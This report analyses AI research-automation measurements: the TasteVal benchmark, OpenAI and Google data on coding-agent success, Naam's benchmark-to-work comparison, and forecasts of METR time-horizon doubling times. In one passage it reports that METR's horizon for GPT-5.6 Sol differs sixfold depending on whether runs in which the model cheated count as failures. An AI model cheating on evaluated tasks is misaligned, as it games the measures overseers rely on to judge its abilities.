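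TasteVal consists of eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing data to train a language model or making a model resist hostile prompts. The model or person being tested only describes experiments. A separate AI agent, always Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the results, which keeps programming skill out of the comparison. Each attempt may use 40 hours of computing on one H100, a graphics processor for AI work, within a total limit of 120 hours.

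Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The experts first spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field, and they could not use AI to design or interpret experiments. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best attempt became the human standard. A model's efficiency multiplier is the computing time the human needed to reach a score divided by the time the model needed to reach the same score. If the expert's final score took 40 hours of computing time and a model first reached it after 20, the multiplier is 2.

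Opus 5.5's multiplier of 2.3 has a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An average attempt by the model cost $282, about one-thirtieth of the $9,123 for an expert. The best multiplier has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

The multiplier does not mean that the model's final results were 2.3 times as good. Jaffe and Sherburn also compared final scores, counting a simple starting solution as 0 and the expert's result as 1. By that measure, model performance has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no acceleration in December 2025. The two measures probably differ because scores rise slowly late in an attempt, so a slightly better researcher can pass the expert's final score many hours earlier. The faster growth rate is the right one for estimating how much more AI can get out of a fixed supply of computing power, and the slower one for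 estimating how good the results will be.

The models' weaknesses also resemble those in METR's judgment tests. In the best human attempts, the experts first measured how much the score varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it could mistake luck for progress. None of 540 solutions that the models submitted contained a component new to the research literature, and neither did about 1,600 further experiments from the most efficient runs. The experts did not invent anything either. Of their solutions, 72% combined existing methods, 20% adjusted a known recipe and 8% changed part of one. The eight problems evidently reward skillful use of known ideas, which is a large part of research but not all of it.

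### What happens without the score

The results are compatible because the agents received very different feedback. In TasteVal, the agent gets a score after each experiment, usually within ten minutes of submission. That score comes from the same kind of data as the final test, so improving one nearly always improves the other. An agent with mediocre judgment can try an idea, see that the score has fallen and drop it. An agent designing an evaluation for METR has to anticipate what the researchers will think, and gets no such correction while it works. TasteVal also sets the problem in advance, and Jaffe and Sherburn say they do not measure the ability to choose problems worth solving. METR's task came much closer to testing that ability.

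A count of messy features does not capture this difference. Jaffe and Sherburn rated their tasks at 7.5 on the 16-feature scale, about twice the average for METR's original suite and close to the suite's maximum of 8. They point out that the features their tasks lack, including unclear measures of progress, are among the most important in frontier research.

They also tested the effect of feedback on four of the eight problems. In the altered versions, they told the model that a hidden score existed but not how it was calculated, and showed it no scores during the attempt. These are the multipliers relative to the experts, who had the usual feedback.

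| Model | With scores | Without scores | Share that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.057 | 40% |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.12 | 0.54 | 49% |

Removing the scores roughly halved both models' efficiency. Opus 5.0 went from slightly more efficient than the experts to about half as efficient. If Opus 5.5 lost a similar share, it would go from 2.3 times as efficient as the experts to about 1.1 times. The experts would presumably also have done worse without scores, so the table understates how well the models compare with people under equal conditions.

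The models built their own tests to make up for the missing scores. Opus 5.0 often assembled them from public data that resembled its guess about the hidden data. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data for testing, and these tests often predicted the hidden score poorly. A capable agent can create some of the feedback that a task lacks, but this works better for a language model's accuracy, which anyone can measure on similar data, than for the usefulness of an evaluation or the quality of a philosophical argument.

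If the time horizon doubles every three months, halving it causes a delay of only three months. But the experiment made the problems messier only by hiding the scores and how they were calculated. The problems were otherwise well defined, and the agent still knew what kind of result to produce. AI is probably further behind on work that also has an unclear goal.

### A fixed lag or slower growth

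Suppose that horizons double every D months on work with clear feedback and every D′ months on work without it, and that the second horizon starts g doublings behind. After t months, the gap in doublings is

g + t(1/D − 1/D′)

If D and D′ are equal, the gap stays at g and every forecast date moves by gD months. If D′ is longer, the gap grows for as long as the trends last. The following times assume a 12-hour horizon on work with clear feedback, a starting gap of one doubling, and D = 3.6 months.

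| Horizon | With clear feedback | Without, same growth rate | Without, doubling every 7.2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month (167 hours) | 14 months | 17 months | 35 months |
| One year (2,000 hours) | 27 months | 30 months | 60 months |

A fixed lag of one doubling on messy tasks would barely change a forecast, but growth at half the rate would more than double the time to both horizons. The two cases look much the same at the start, so researchers cannot distinguish them with a single comparison between tidy and messy tasks. After a year, the slower rate would have widened the gap by a factor of 3.2, which could easily escape notice because METR's interval for a single model's horizon typically extends by a factor of two in each direction. After two years, the gap would have widened tenfold, which should be visible. To distinguish the two cases, researchers would need results from several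 generations of models on the same low-feedback tasks, graded to the same standard.

No study yet combines a long span of models, very messy tasks, and a numerical scale. Kwa and colleagues tested models released over more than two years, but none of their tasks was as messy as writing a research paper. METR's grades for evaluation design compare only two dates, using a few verbal ratings such as "clearly below" and "borderline above". The grades show improvement, but nobody can calculate a doubling time from them.

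Jaffe and Sherburn tested only two models without scores. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 5.0, the multiplier grew eightfold with scores and 9.5-fold without them, so the gap narrowed slightly if anything. But the 95% intervals for the share of the multiplier that remained without scores run from 13 to 110% for Opus 4.5 and from 19 to 104% for Opus 5.0. If Opus 4.5 had lost nothing and Opus 5.0 had kept only 19%, efficiency without scores would have grown just 1.5-fold. That combination is unlikely, but with four problems and two models, the experiment cannot rule out a much slower trend without scores.

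The same study has a longer series on a related skill, predicting the score of an experiment before anyone runs it. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models from GPT-4 Turbo onward descriptions of 1,173 experiments, along with earlier results from the same attempts. A simple guess is that the next score will equal the last one, and random variation limits how accurate any prediction can be. The best models have closed about half the gap between the accuracy of that guess and the limit, and the fitted trend would close 90% of it by October 2030. Models are therefore getting better at judging experiments before feedback, although prediction error has no fixed relation to a time horizon. The models also saw previous scores, which a person choosing a new field of research would not have.

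Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish, Newsroom America reports. However, evaluators can test older models on new tasks instead of waiting two years for new models. Jaffe and Sherburn ran models from as far back as 2023 on newly written problems, and METR could do the same with evaluation design wherever the old models are still available. Its researchers would have to grade all the designs together, without knowing which model wrote each one, so that their standard did not rise as the models improved. This would mainly require more of the researchers' time, since each additional model would produce more designs that no program can grade.

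## Company records of agents at work

AI companies can check how often agents succeed at the tasks that employees give them. In 2026 OpenAI published success rates for such tasks, and Google released findings about its internal work. Agents succeeded at OpenAI's tasks much less often than expected from METR's time horizons.

### How OpenAI scored its researchers' requests

OpenAI described its method in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) and published newer results in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026). The tasks are requests that members of its research organization made to coding agents in their daily work. OpenAI calls all these people researchers, including those who build infrastructure or manage projects, and its data cover most of their agent use. The tasks include only the work that people chose to delegate, so they are not a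 representative sample of AI research.

In the September analysis, an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need to do them. It left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, and its chart of success over time also omits any point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

Leaving out tasks with unclear outcomes could bias the success rate in either direction. Suppose agents succeed on 46% of the tasks with a clear outcome, and a third of all tasks have an unclear one. If agents actually succeeded on 20% of the unclear tasks, their overall success rate would be 37%. If they succeeded on 70%, it would be 54%.

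For November, OpenAI updated the method and estimated how often agents finished a task without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results for two ranges of task length.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Counting only successes without intervention lowers these rates considerably. In the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the previous six months involved at least one intervention. If that was still true in October, agents succeeded on more than 70% of such tasks, with or without help.

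Success also depended on the type of work. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded without intervention on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. On a success curve with METR's typical slope of 0.6, a task would have to become 16 times as long for the success rate to fall that much. The monitoring tasks may have been shorter, but a single horizon for "AI research" evidently averages over very different kinds of work.

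In September, OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern. It defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The low success rates are consistent with this claim. If the decline between the two October bands continued at the same rate, agents would complete about one in six 24-hour tasks without help, and more with the direction that OpenAI's definition allows. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes the company as saying that humans are still central to AI development.

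### What Google found

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) concludes that some components of AI research and development inside the company are becoming automated, with humans still involved, but that the process as a whole has not accelerated significantly.

Both can be true because the work that agents can't do limits how fast research can go overall. If agents did a fifth of the work instantly, the other four fifths would take as long as before, and research would go only 1.25 times as fast. OpenAI makes the same point about its own figures, warning that the tasks hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' effort and that computing power may also become a bottleneck.

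Google's finding is about the speed of research, so it can't confirm or refute a task horizon. Agents with long horizons would barely speed up research if most projects were waiting for computing time, and agents with short horizons might speed it up a lot if people could split projects into small pieces. But the finding counts against any forecast that relies on a long benchmark horizon as evidence that research has already accelerated. It applies only to Google, and METR has found faster progress at Anthropic.

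### Naam's comparison

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, technology writer Naam (2026) argues that company data contradict both METR's chart and the forecasts based on it. The essay appeared on November 21, three days after OpenAI's newer figures. Naam attributes the conflict partly to automatically scored benchmarks being biased toward clear-cut tasks, and credits METR with trying to correct this bias in the update that Kinniment and colleagues published on November 20.

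The comparison uses horizons at 80% success. Naam's central estimate is about 12 minutes for OpenAI's internal work and about nine minutes for Google's. Naam divides the horizons that benchmarks and forecasts imply for the same period by these estimates to get the following benchmark-to-work ratios.

| Source of the benchmark or forecast horizon | Ratio to OpenAI's work | Ratio to Google's work |
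|---|---|---|
| Best model on September 1, converted from its ECI score | 133 | 177 |
| The *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |
| Each company's own models, converted from their ECI scores | 33 | 41 |

The first row uses an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. The ratios in the last row are much smaller because they compare benchmark scores and internal work for the same models. They better measure the gap between benchmarks and work, because the first row also includes the best model's lead over the models that OpenAI and Google staff were using. That lead accounts for a factor of about four, or two of the seven doublings in the ratio of 133.

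The second row tests a forecast instead of a benchmark. *AI 2027* is a scenario from 2025 in which AI progress becomes explosive within a few years. In August 2025, when GPT-5 had just scored an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, a reader replying to tdko pointed out that the scenario's superexponential curve reached four hours by the end of the year. Opus 4.5, released that November, reached only 27 minutes on the old suite. The ratio of 111 therefore reflects both the scenario's error about the benchmark and the gap between the benchmark and real work.

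### Converting an index score into hours

The 26.7 hours is a converted score, not a measured horizon. The ECI has no unit of time, so to turn a score E into a horizon h, a forecaster can take models that have both numbers and fit a line such as

log₂(h) = a + bE

The forecaster then puts a newer model's score into the formula to estimate its horizon if METR has not tested the model or if the horizon is too long for METR's suite. But the line is least certain for the newest models, because few earlier models with such high scores have reliable horizon estimates. Also, h is an exponential function of E, so a small error in b can become a large error in hours.

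METR's results suggest that 26.7 hours is too long. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of a little over an hour when Anthropic released it in February. To reach 26.7 hours by September 1, the longest 80% horizon would have had to double four and a half times in just under seven months, or once every month and a half. Kinniment and colleagues found a doubling time of 3.6 months for 50% horizons. At that rate, the 80% horizon would have been about 4.4 hours in September, which lowers the ratios from 133 and 177 to 22 and 29. The best models may have been ahead of that trend, but an index conversion is not enough evidence that they were ahead by a factor of six.

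Naam discusses the objection that the ECI might not be the ideal measure. This is a strong objection to the two largest ratios but a weaker one to the overall argument, because ratios of 20 to 30 would still be large. Kwa and colleagues defended METR's trend against the possibility that every horizon was wrong by a factor of ten, which is smaller than any ratio in Naam's comparison.

### Flatter curves or shorter horizons

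A company's success rates could be lower than METR's in two ways. Its success curve might have the same slope as METR's but be shifted toward shorter tasks, which would shorten horizons by the same factor at every success rate. Or its curve might be flatter, so that agents often fail even on short tasks. The company's horizon would then be shorter than METR's by a larger factor at 80% success than at 50%.

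OpenAI's bands allow a rough comparison with the slope of METR's curves. The bands' midpoints on a logarithmic scale are about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, exactly one doubling apart, so the slope of OpenAI's curve is the difference between the log-odds of success in the two bands. This slope was 0.69 in March and 0.46 in October. METR's curves have an average slope of about 0.6, with about 0.56 for GPT-5 and 0.4 for Opus 4.6. OpenAI's curve therefore looks like a normal METR curve shifted toward shorter tasks. It is much steeper than the curve Mertens and colleagues found for written office assignments, which was a quarter as steep as METR's.

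Two points are a weak basis for a slope, though. If each of the October rates were wrong by five percentage points, the slope could be anything from almost zero to 0.9. The longer tasks may also have differed in type from the shorter ones.

A curve through the October rates has a 50% horizon of 2 hours 13 minutes and an 80% horizon of 16 minutes, close to Naam's central estimate of 12 minutes. The 50% horizon lies inside the lower band, but the 80% horizon is about three doublings below that band. If the curve instead has the typical slope of 0.6 and passes midway between the two rates, the 50% horizon rises only to 2 hours 33 minutes, while the 80% horizon almost doubles to 31 minutes. A comparison at 50% success would therefore have been more reliable than Naam's at 80%, although 80% is closer to what many employers need.

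METR's direct measurement of an OpenAI model gives a smaller ratio than Naam's. In June, GPT-5.6 Sol had a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure. With a slope of 0.6, such a model should complete 77% of 2.8-hour tasks and 65% of 5.7-hour ones, compared with the 46% and 35% that OpenAI recorded. The ratio between the two 50% horizons is about 5. At another success rate p, the ratio R is

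R(p) = R(50%) · 2^(log(p/(1−p)) · (1/w − 1/b))

where w is the slope for everyday work and b the slope for the benchmark. If the slopes are equal, the ratio is the same at every success rate. With w = 0.46 and b = 0.6, a ratio of 5 at 50% success becomes about 8 at 80%.

OpenAI's researchers were probably using stronger agents by October. If the benchmark horizon of the company's models had doubled every 3.6 months since June, the ratios of benchmark to internal horizons would be about 11 at 50% success and 18 at 80%. The benchmark horizons are still uncertain, because METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was more than six times as long when METR excluded the runs that involved cheating. Using the longer estimate would raise all these ratios by the same factor. But by every estimate, agents' horizons were several times shorter on OpenAI's internal tasks than on METR's.

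### Tasks nobody could complete

Naam also considers the objection that some of the delegated tasks were impossible. A researcher might ask an agent to fix a result that was already correct, or to find an improvement that does not exist. Benchmark designers try to remove such tasks, but people making everyday requests often can't know in advance which are impossible. Counting these tasks as failures makes the agent look worse than a person who would also have failed.

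As with faulty benchmark tasks, the effect is largest at high success rates. If 10% of the requests in both bands were impossible, agents' October success rates on the rest would be 51% and 39%, and the 80% horizon would rise from 16 minutes to 26. If 20% were impossible, the horizon would rise to 44 minutes, which would shrink the ratio of 33 to about 12. More than 40% of the requests would have to be impossible for OpenAI's rates to match what METR's curve for GPT-5.6 Sol predicts. The share can't be nearly that high for monitoring training runs, since agents succeeded on 79% of those tasks, but it might be higher for attempts to invent something new.

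The intervention rule creates a similar problem, because OpenAI's measure doesn't count a task as an unaided success if a researcher interrupts the agent, whether to rescue it from a mistake, because the plan has changed, or because the researcher has noticed a shortcut. METR's agents work without interruption and sometimes recover from their own mistakes, so part of the difference in success rates may come from how closely people supervise agents at work. To tell these cases apart, OpenAI would have to record why people intervened.

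### Whose hours the estimates describe

METR's human times are for newcomers, whereas OpenAI's estimates might be for researchers who already know the code, although its September report refers only to "a human". In METR's small experiment on its own software, outside contractors took around 80 minutes longer than maintainers, regardless of how long the maintainers took. If that held at OpenAI, a task that takes an insider 12 minutes would take a newcomer 92. The company's 80% horizon would then be almost eight times as long when measured in newcomers' time, and the ratio of 33 would fall to about four.

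A fixed number of extra minutes makes much less difference to longer tasks. It would lengthen the 50% horizon of 2 hours 13 minutes by a factor of only 1.6. This could explain why the gap between benchmarks and work seems so much larger in Naam's comparison at 80% than in one at 50%.

Errors in the time estimates could also contribute to the difference. ErnestScribbler tested a systematic error of a factor of 2.3. If METR's times were too long by that factor and OpenAI's were too short by the same factor, the two errors together would account for a ratio of about five. Errors in the opposite directions could just as well make the measured difference smaller than the true one.

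If a fifth of the requests were impossible and newcomers needed 80 extra minutes, OpenAI's 12 minutes would become 32 after the first correction and 112 after the second, and the ratio would fall from 33 to 3.5. If the human times were also off by a factor of 2.3, in the direction that lowers the ratio, it would fall to 1.5. Several ordinary differences in measurement could therefore explain most of Naam's ratio, but only if nearly all of them favored the benchmark, which no published data show.

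### Anthropic's possible lead

Naam also considers the objection that OpenAI and Google may be poor guides to the frontier if Anthropic is far ahead. Comparing each company's benchmark scores with its own internal work mostly avoids this problem and still gives ratios of 33 and 41. Anthropic's lead could explain these ratios only if its agents were much better at real work than their benchmark scores suggest and its competitors' agents were much worse.

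Anthropic has not published records as detailed as OpenAI's, so outsiders can't calculate a ratio for the company. Naam criticizes Anthropic for having METR redact the most compelling evidence of faster progress. In a small test by Hong, Claude Fable 5.2 and every other model tested fell short of the standard that Epoch AI sets for its own employees, which counts against the idea that Anthropic has closed the gap.

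### What people choose to delegate

The requests in the logs are probably easier for agents than AI research as a whole, because people seldom delegate work when they expect the agent to fail. In August, very little of the text that OpenAI's agents produced was still high-level planning. If agents had to attempt all of a researcher's work, their success rates would presumably be lower and the benchmark-to-work ratio higher. This effect works in the opposite direction to the corrections for impossible tasks and newcomers' hours, and nobody knows which is larger.

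The tasks people delegate also change over time, and OpenAI found that its researchers increasingly give agents longer and higher-level ones. Sorting tasks by length adjusts for part of this change, but tasks of the same length can still differ greatly in difficulty. If researchers delegate harder tasks as agents improve, the recorded success rate rises more slowly than the agents' ability.

A hypothetical example shows how a change in what people delegate can hide progress. In March, half of the delegated three-hour tasks are easy and half are hard. Agents succeed on 40% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, or 25% overall. By October, they succeed on 75% of the easy tasks and 40% of the hard ones, but 80% of the delegated tasks are now hard, so the overall rate is 47%. With March's mix of tasks it would have been 57.5%, so the shift toward harder tasks has hidden about a third of the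 improvement.

The mix of tasks can also shift toward work that agents do well. OpenAI reported that the use of agents for monitoring runs, the type of task with the 79% success rate, grew notably between January and August. If the logs contained only monitoring and serving code, and success rates stayed at 79% and 25% throughout the year, an increase in monitoring from 10% to 30% of tasks would raise overall success from 30% to 41% without any improvement in the agents. OpenAI warned in November that researchers may have changed which tasks they assign, so the figures do not isolate changes in capability.

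A benchmark avoids this problem by giving every model the same tasks. A company could do something similar by saving a sample of requests from March, with the code and data as they were then, and running October's agents on them. The rerun would lack the researcher who answered the original agent's questions, but it would show how much of the rise came from better agents.

### What usage records add

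Company records provide information about agents' usefulness that no fixed benchmark can. The mix of tasks matches real work, and agents must work with existing code and users' incomplete instructions. The records also show how often people step in and whether they keep using agents after failures.

OpenAI's researchers have kept using agents. By mid-August, agents across the research organization were working 3.1 eight-hour days for each day of human work. At OpenAI's list prices, the median researcher's daily use would have cost more than $600, rising to $2,400 by October. At the 90th percentile, it rose from more than $7,000 to $23,000. Part of the increase may reflect a shift to more expensive models, and OpenAI does not pay list prices for its own models. Still, people were giving agents more work even though the agents finished fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks without help.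 One would expect this where people can easily step in or a partial result is useful. An 80% horizon of 12 minutes is therefore a poor guide to how useful the agents were.

In a survey, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's staff to keep frontier coding agents. If that answer is accurate, six people with agents would get at least as much done as ten people without them. The choice was hypothetical, so the researchers may have exaggerated, but their answer suggests that agents bring large benefits even though they still need a lot of supervision.

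Some work that no benchmark covers also seems to be changing. Researchers now post fewer questions in one of OpenAI's main internal support channels, and one team has stopped holding office hours for troubleshooting experiments. Benchmarks seldom test how well an agent can answer a colleague's question about a broken system, yet such help can save a lot of time even if the agent never completes a long task alone.

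All of these records come from AI companies, whose staff are unusually skilled with agents and can use the newest models. Their work is also mostly software, where agents do best. Other employers may see a larger gap between how agents perform on benchmarks and in everyday work, so the records are weak evidence about how soon AI could automate most paid work.

### Whether the gap is growing

Naam says the gap between forecasts and reality is widening every month, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than forecast. If this continued, it would damage the extrapolation more than a large but constant ratio between forecasts and reality would.

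OpenAI's two bands give very different growth rates depending on how an analyst draws the success curve. The following horizons use either the slope implied by each month's two success rates or METR's typical slope of 0.6 for both months.

| Curve and success rate | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slopes from the bands, 50% | 51 min | 2 h 13 min | 5 months |
| Slopes from the bands, 80% | 13 min | 16 min | 19 months |
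| Slope of 0.6, 50% | 40 min | 2 h 33 min | 3.6 months |
| Slope of 0.6, 80% | 8 min | 31 min | 3.6 months |

With a fixed slope, horizons at OpenAI doubled as fast as Kinniment and colleagues found on METR's tasks. With slopes taken from the bands, the curve flattened as it rose, so the 80% horizon barely moved while the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold. Benchmark horizons that double every 3.6 months would grow 3.8-fold over the same seven months. The benchmark-to-work ratio at 80% success therefore either tripled or did not change, and the published rates for these two bands fit both about equally well.

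The size of the ratio is easier to establish than its trend, because an error of a factor of two would still leave 33 far above 1. Benchmark horizons would grow only about 2.2-fold over the four months Naam examined, so an error of that size in one of the months could create the appearance of a widening gap or hide a real one. A consistent error in the human times would cancel out of the growth rate, but a change in what researchers delegate would not, and OpenAI has reported such a change.

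## Trend studies: will doubling times hold?

Forecasts of when AI will be able to complete month-long tasks depend more on the doubling time than on any one model's horizon. METR's first estimate of the doubling time, in March 2025, was about seven months, and its latest, from November 2026, is about half that. Forecasters disagree about whether growth will continue at the faster pace, slow down or speed up further.

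### The record of doubling times

In July 2025, METR described the task-horizon doubling time as seven months, "possibly accelerating to every 4 months in 2024". A month later, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, estimated separate rates for 2024 and 2025 in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025).

| Source | Models released | Task suite | Doubling time |
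|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues | 2019 to 2025 | TH1 | 207 days |
| Redwood Research | 2024 | TH1 | about 185 days |
| Redwood Research | 2025, to August | TH1 | about 135 days |
| METR, January 2026 | since 2023 | TH1.1 | 131 days |
| METR, January 2026 | since 2024 | TH1.1 | 89 days |
| Kinniment and colleagues | to November 2026 | TH1.1 and TH2 | 3.6 months (110 days) |

The evidence for a faster pace since 2023 depends partly on the task suite. On the original suite, METR's 95% interval for the doubling time of models released since 2023 ran from 129 to 211 days, which just includes the seven-month rate. On TH1.1, the interval runs from 107 to 161 days, which excludes that rate. The November doubling time is also longer than the 89 days from January, so the estimates do not show each doubling taking less time than the one before, although the two figures come from different tasks.

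In April 2026, Epoch AI tested eight growth patterns by fitting each to data from older models and checking how well it predicted the next six months. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, predicted best for METR's horizons and two other measures. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, started higher and improved two to three times as fast. The analysis used the logarithm of the horizon, so each straight line represents exponential growth. Several curves that bend steadily upward predicted almost as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

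### How earlier forecasts fared

Some forecasts have predicted faster growth than occurred. Greenblatt thought a large expansion of reinforcement learning might bring the 50% horizon to eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5 reached only 2 hours 17 minutes. The *AI 2027* scenario missed by more, since its 80% horizon for the end of 2025 was about three doublings too long. A reader in the discussion started by tdko noted that the scenario also required a score of 85% on the SWE-bench coding benchmark by the end of August 2025. The best score at the time was about 75%.

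After GPT-5, Greenblatt concluded that progress in 2025 had been somewhat faster than before, with no very large jump. Greenblatt predicted a doubling time of about 170 days for the next two years. At that rate, the 50% horizon would reach two weeks around the start of 2028. Greenblatt also lowered the probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%.

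This forecast soon looked too slow. Doubling every 170 days from GPT-5 gives a time horizon of about five hours by February 2026, or seven and a half hours starting from GPT-5's longer estimate on TH1.1. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 that month was 12 hours.

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast a median of 24 hours for the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year, with a 60% chance of a value between about 15 and 40 hours. By March, *I underestimated AI capabilities again* described this forecast as much too conservative. After Opus 4.6, reaching the median would take only one more doubling in ten months, while even the old seven-month doubling time would have given about 35 hours. Cotra's new guess was more than 100 hours, close to the 96 hours implied by a doubling time of 3.6 months.

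Cotra did not take the 12-hour estimate literally because its interval was so wide, but the results on individual tasks also suggested a long time horizon. Opus 4.6 at least sometimes solved 14 of METR's 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, and it solved four of them reliably.

The forecasts that proved too fast assumed a sharp break in the trend, and the ones that proved too slow stayed close to its long-run average. Most errors were between one and three doublings, or 4 to 11 months at the current rate. That is small for a ten-year forecast but large for one that gives a date in 2027.

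### Reinforcement learning as a temporary boost

The LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons*, which put recent growth at tenfold a year, predicted that the pace would slow in 2026 or 2027. It attributed the faster growth to reinforcement learning. AI companies used to devote only a small part of their training compute to this method, so they could expand it many times over without using much more compute overall. Once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share, it can grow only about as fast as total training compute.

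To estimate how long such a boost might last, suppose a company's total training compute grows fourfold a year and reinforcement learning starts with 1% of it. If compute for reinforcement learning grows fortyfold a year, it will use up the total after two years, and if it grows tenfold, after five. Outsiders can't tell which case is closer to the truth, because companies publish little about how they divide their compute. The post's author guessed in early 2026 that the expansion probably couldn't continue for much more than another year.

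The gains from the boost would remain after it ended. Two years of doubling every 3.5 months instead of every seven makes horizons about 11 times as long as they would otherwise be, equivalent to two extra years of progress at the old rate. A slowdown would also now do little to delay the first milestone, a one-month horizon. If the frontier horizon has doubled every 3.6 months since Opus 4.6 and returns to the seven-month rate in January 2027, it will still reach one month in mid-2027. A one-year horizon would be delayed from May 2028 to the summer of 2029.

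The 80% horizon trend gives this explanation some support. A commenter on the post observed that the 80% horizon hardly moved after GPT-4, rose quickly as companies expanded reinforcement learning, and returned to its earlier slope after o3. Between o3 and Opus 4.6, the best 80% horizon doubled about every six months and the best 50% horizon in less than four, though this again compares only two models, measured on different suites. Greenblatt also noted that the 2025 data could reflect a one-time increase with o3.

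Epoch AI's results count against a purely one-time increase, since reasoning models started higher and also improved faster. They don't rule out a boost lasting several years, which would look the same as a permanently steeper trend until it ended. METR's November estimate shows no slowdown yet, but the post's deadline for a full return to the old rate was the end of 2027.

*METR Time Horizons* also mentions Toby Ord's rival explanation, that much of the recent growth comes from letting models use more compute while they work on a task. That would make the growth temporary too, because the cost of each attempt can't keep rising forever. But companies got the recent gains without increasing their total compute faster than before. The post concludes that progress depends less on compute than people had believed. It names better tools and continual learning, the ability to keep learning after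 training, as possible sources of further growth.

### Limits on compute, money and long tasks

METR says an S-curve fits its data poorly because it has seen no sign of horizon growth slowing. It also says that the early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so small differences in the data can produce very different ceilings. Anyone who expects a plateau therefore has to base their argument on what drives the growth.

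Money is one possible limit. According to *METR Time Horizons*, companies would have to spend trillions of dollars to keep expanding compute at the current pace after 2030. Larger data centers also need more electricity and take longer to build. So far, revenue has grown fast enough to help pay for the expansion. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, not counting Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in the first part of 2026. Growth sped up partly because Anthropic, which was growing tenfold a year, made up a larger share of the total. Eightfold annual growth can't continue for long, since it would take a company from $50 billion in revenue to $3.2 trillion in two years.

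Long tasks are also expensive to make. The human attempts in METR's 2025 study took 2,529 hours in total, enough time for only 15 attempts at a month-long task. At METR's rates of $50 to $100 an hour, each would cost between $8,000 and $17,000. About half of METR's earlier attempts at longer tasks failed. Long tasks also make training harder for developers, because reinforcement learning requires many attempts at each task, and an agent has to use far more compute on a month-long task than on an hour-long one before a program can check whether it succeeded.

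### A model of horizons under a compute slowdown

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, calculate how much slower growth in compute would delay long horizons. Their model begins with effective compute, which is training compute C multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, A. If better algorithms let a company train an equally good model with half the compute, A has doubled. The horizon Y depends only on effective compute:

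Y = F(AC)

Algorithms improve through experiments, which use an amount of compute E:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

The exponent β describes how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve, and λ describes how much additional experiments help. If E keeps growing at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that rate.

Now suppose that raising effective compute by 1% lengthens the horizon by γ percent, and that compute for training and for experiments both grow at rate g. The horizon then grows at the rate

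γ · (1 + λ/β) · g

If γ, λ and β are constant, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the horizon. Whitfill and colleagues argue that γ has been roughly constant, because compute and horizons both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025.

Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in training compute but use nearly the same algorithms. They inferred most of the horizons from other benchmarks. On logarithmic scales, horizons rose with compute in nearly a straight line over about four orders of magnitude, with a common slope of 0.45 after adjusting for how efficiently each model used its compute. The line flattened somewhat at the top, and they do not consider the test decisive.

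The estimates fit METR's long-run trend well. With γ at 0.45 and λ/β at 0.95, a figure the paper takes from earlier work on OpenAI, fourfold annual growth in compute implies that the horizon doubles every 6.8 months. If compute only doubled each year, the horizon would take almost 14 months to double.

Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projections of its compute spending in their forecast. Those projections grow at about the historical rate until around 2028 and more slowly after that. As a result, a one-week 50% horizon arrives two years later than simple extrapolation suggests, a one-month 50% horizon arrives four years later (2033 instead of 2029), and a one-month 80% horizon arrives seven years later. Later milestones are delayed more because more of the doublings they require fall in the period of slower growth.

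The delays would be longer if the flattening in the test is real. When Whitfill and colleagues let γ fall as compute rises, the delay to a one-week horizon grows from two years to seven. Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference. If compute grew half as fast while hiring continued as before, horizon growth would fall by about 45% instead of 50%.

The paper's dates already look too late, because horizons have grown faster since it appeared. The following dates start from Opus 4.6 and assume that the growth rate of horizons halves in January 2028.

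| Horizon and initial doubling time | Steady growth | Growth halves in 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| One month, 7 months | May 2028 | September 2028 |
| One year, 7 months | June 2030 | November 2032 |
| One month, 3.6 months | April 2027 | April 2027 |
| One year, 3.6 months | May 2028 | September 2028 |

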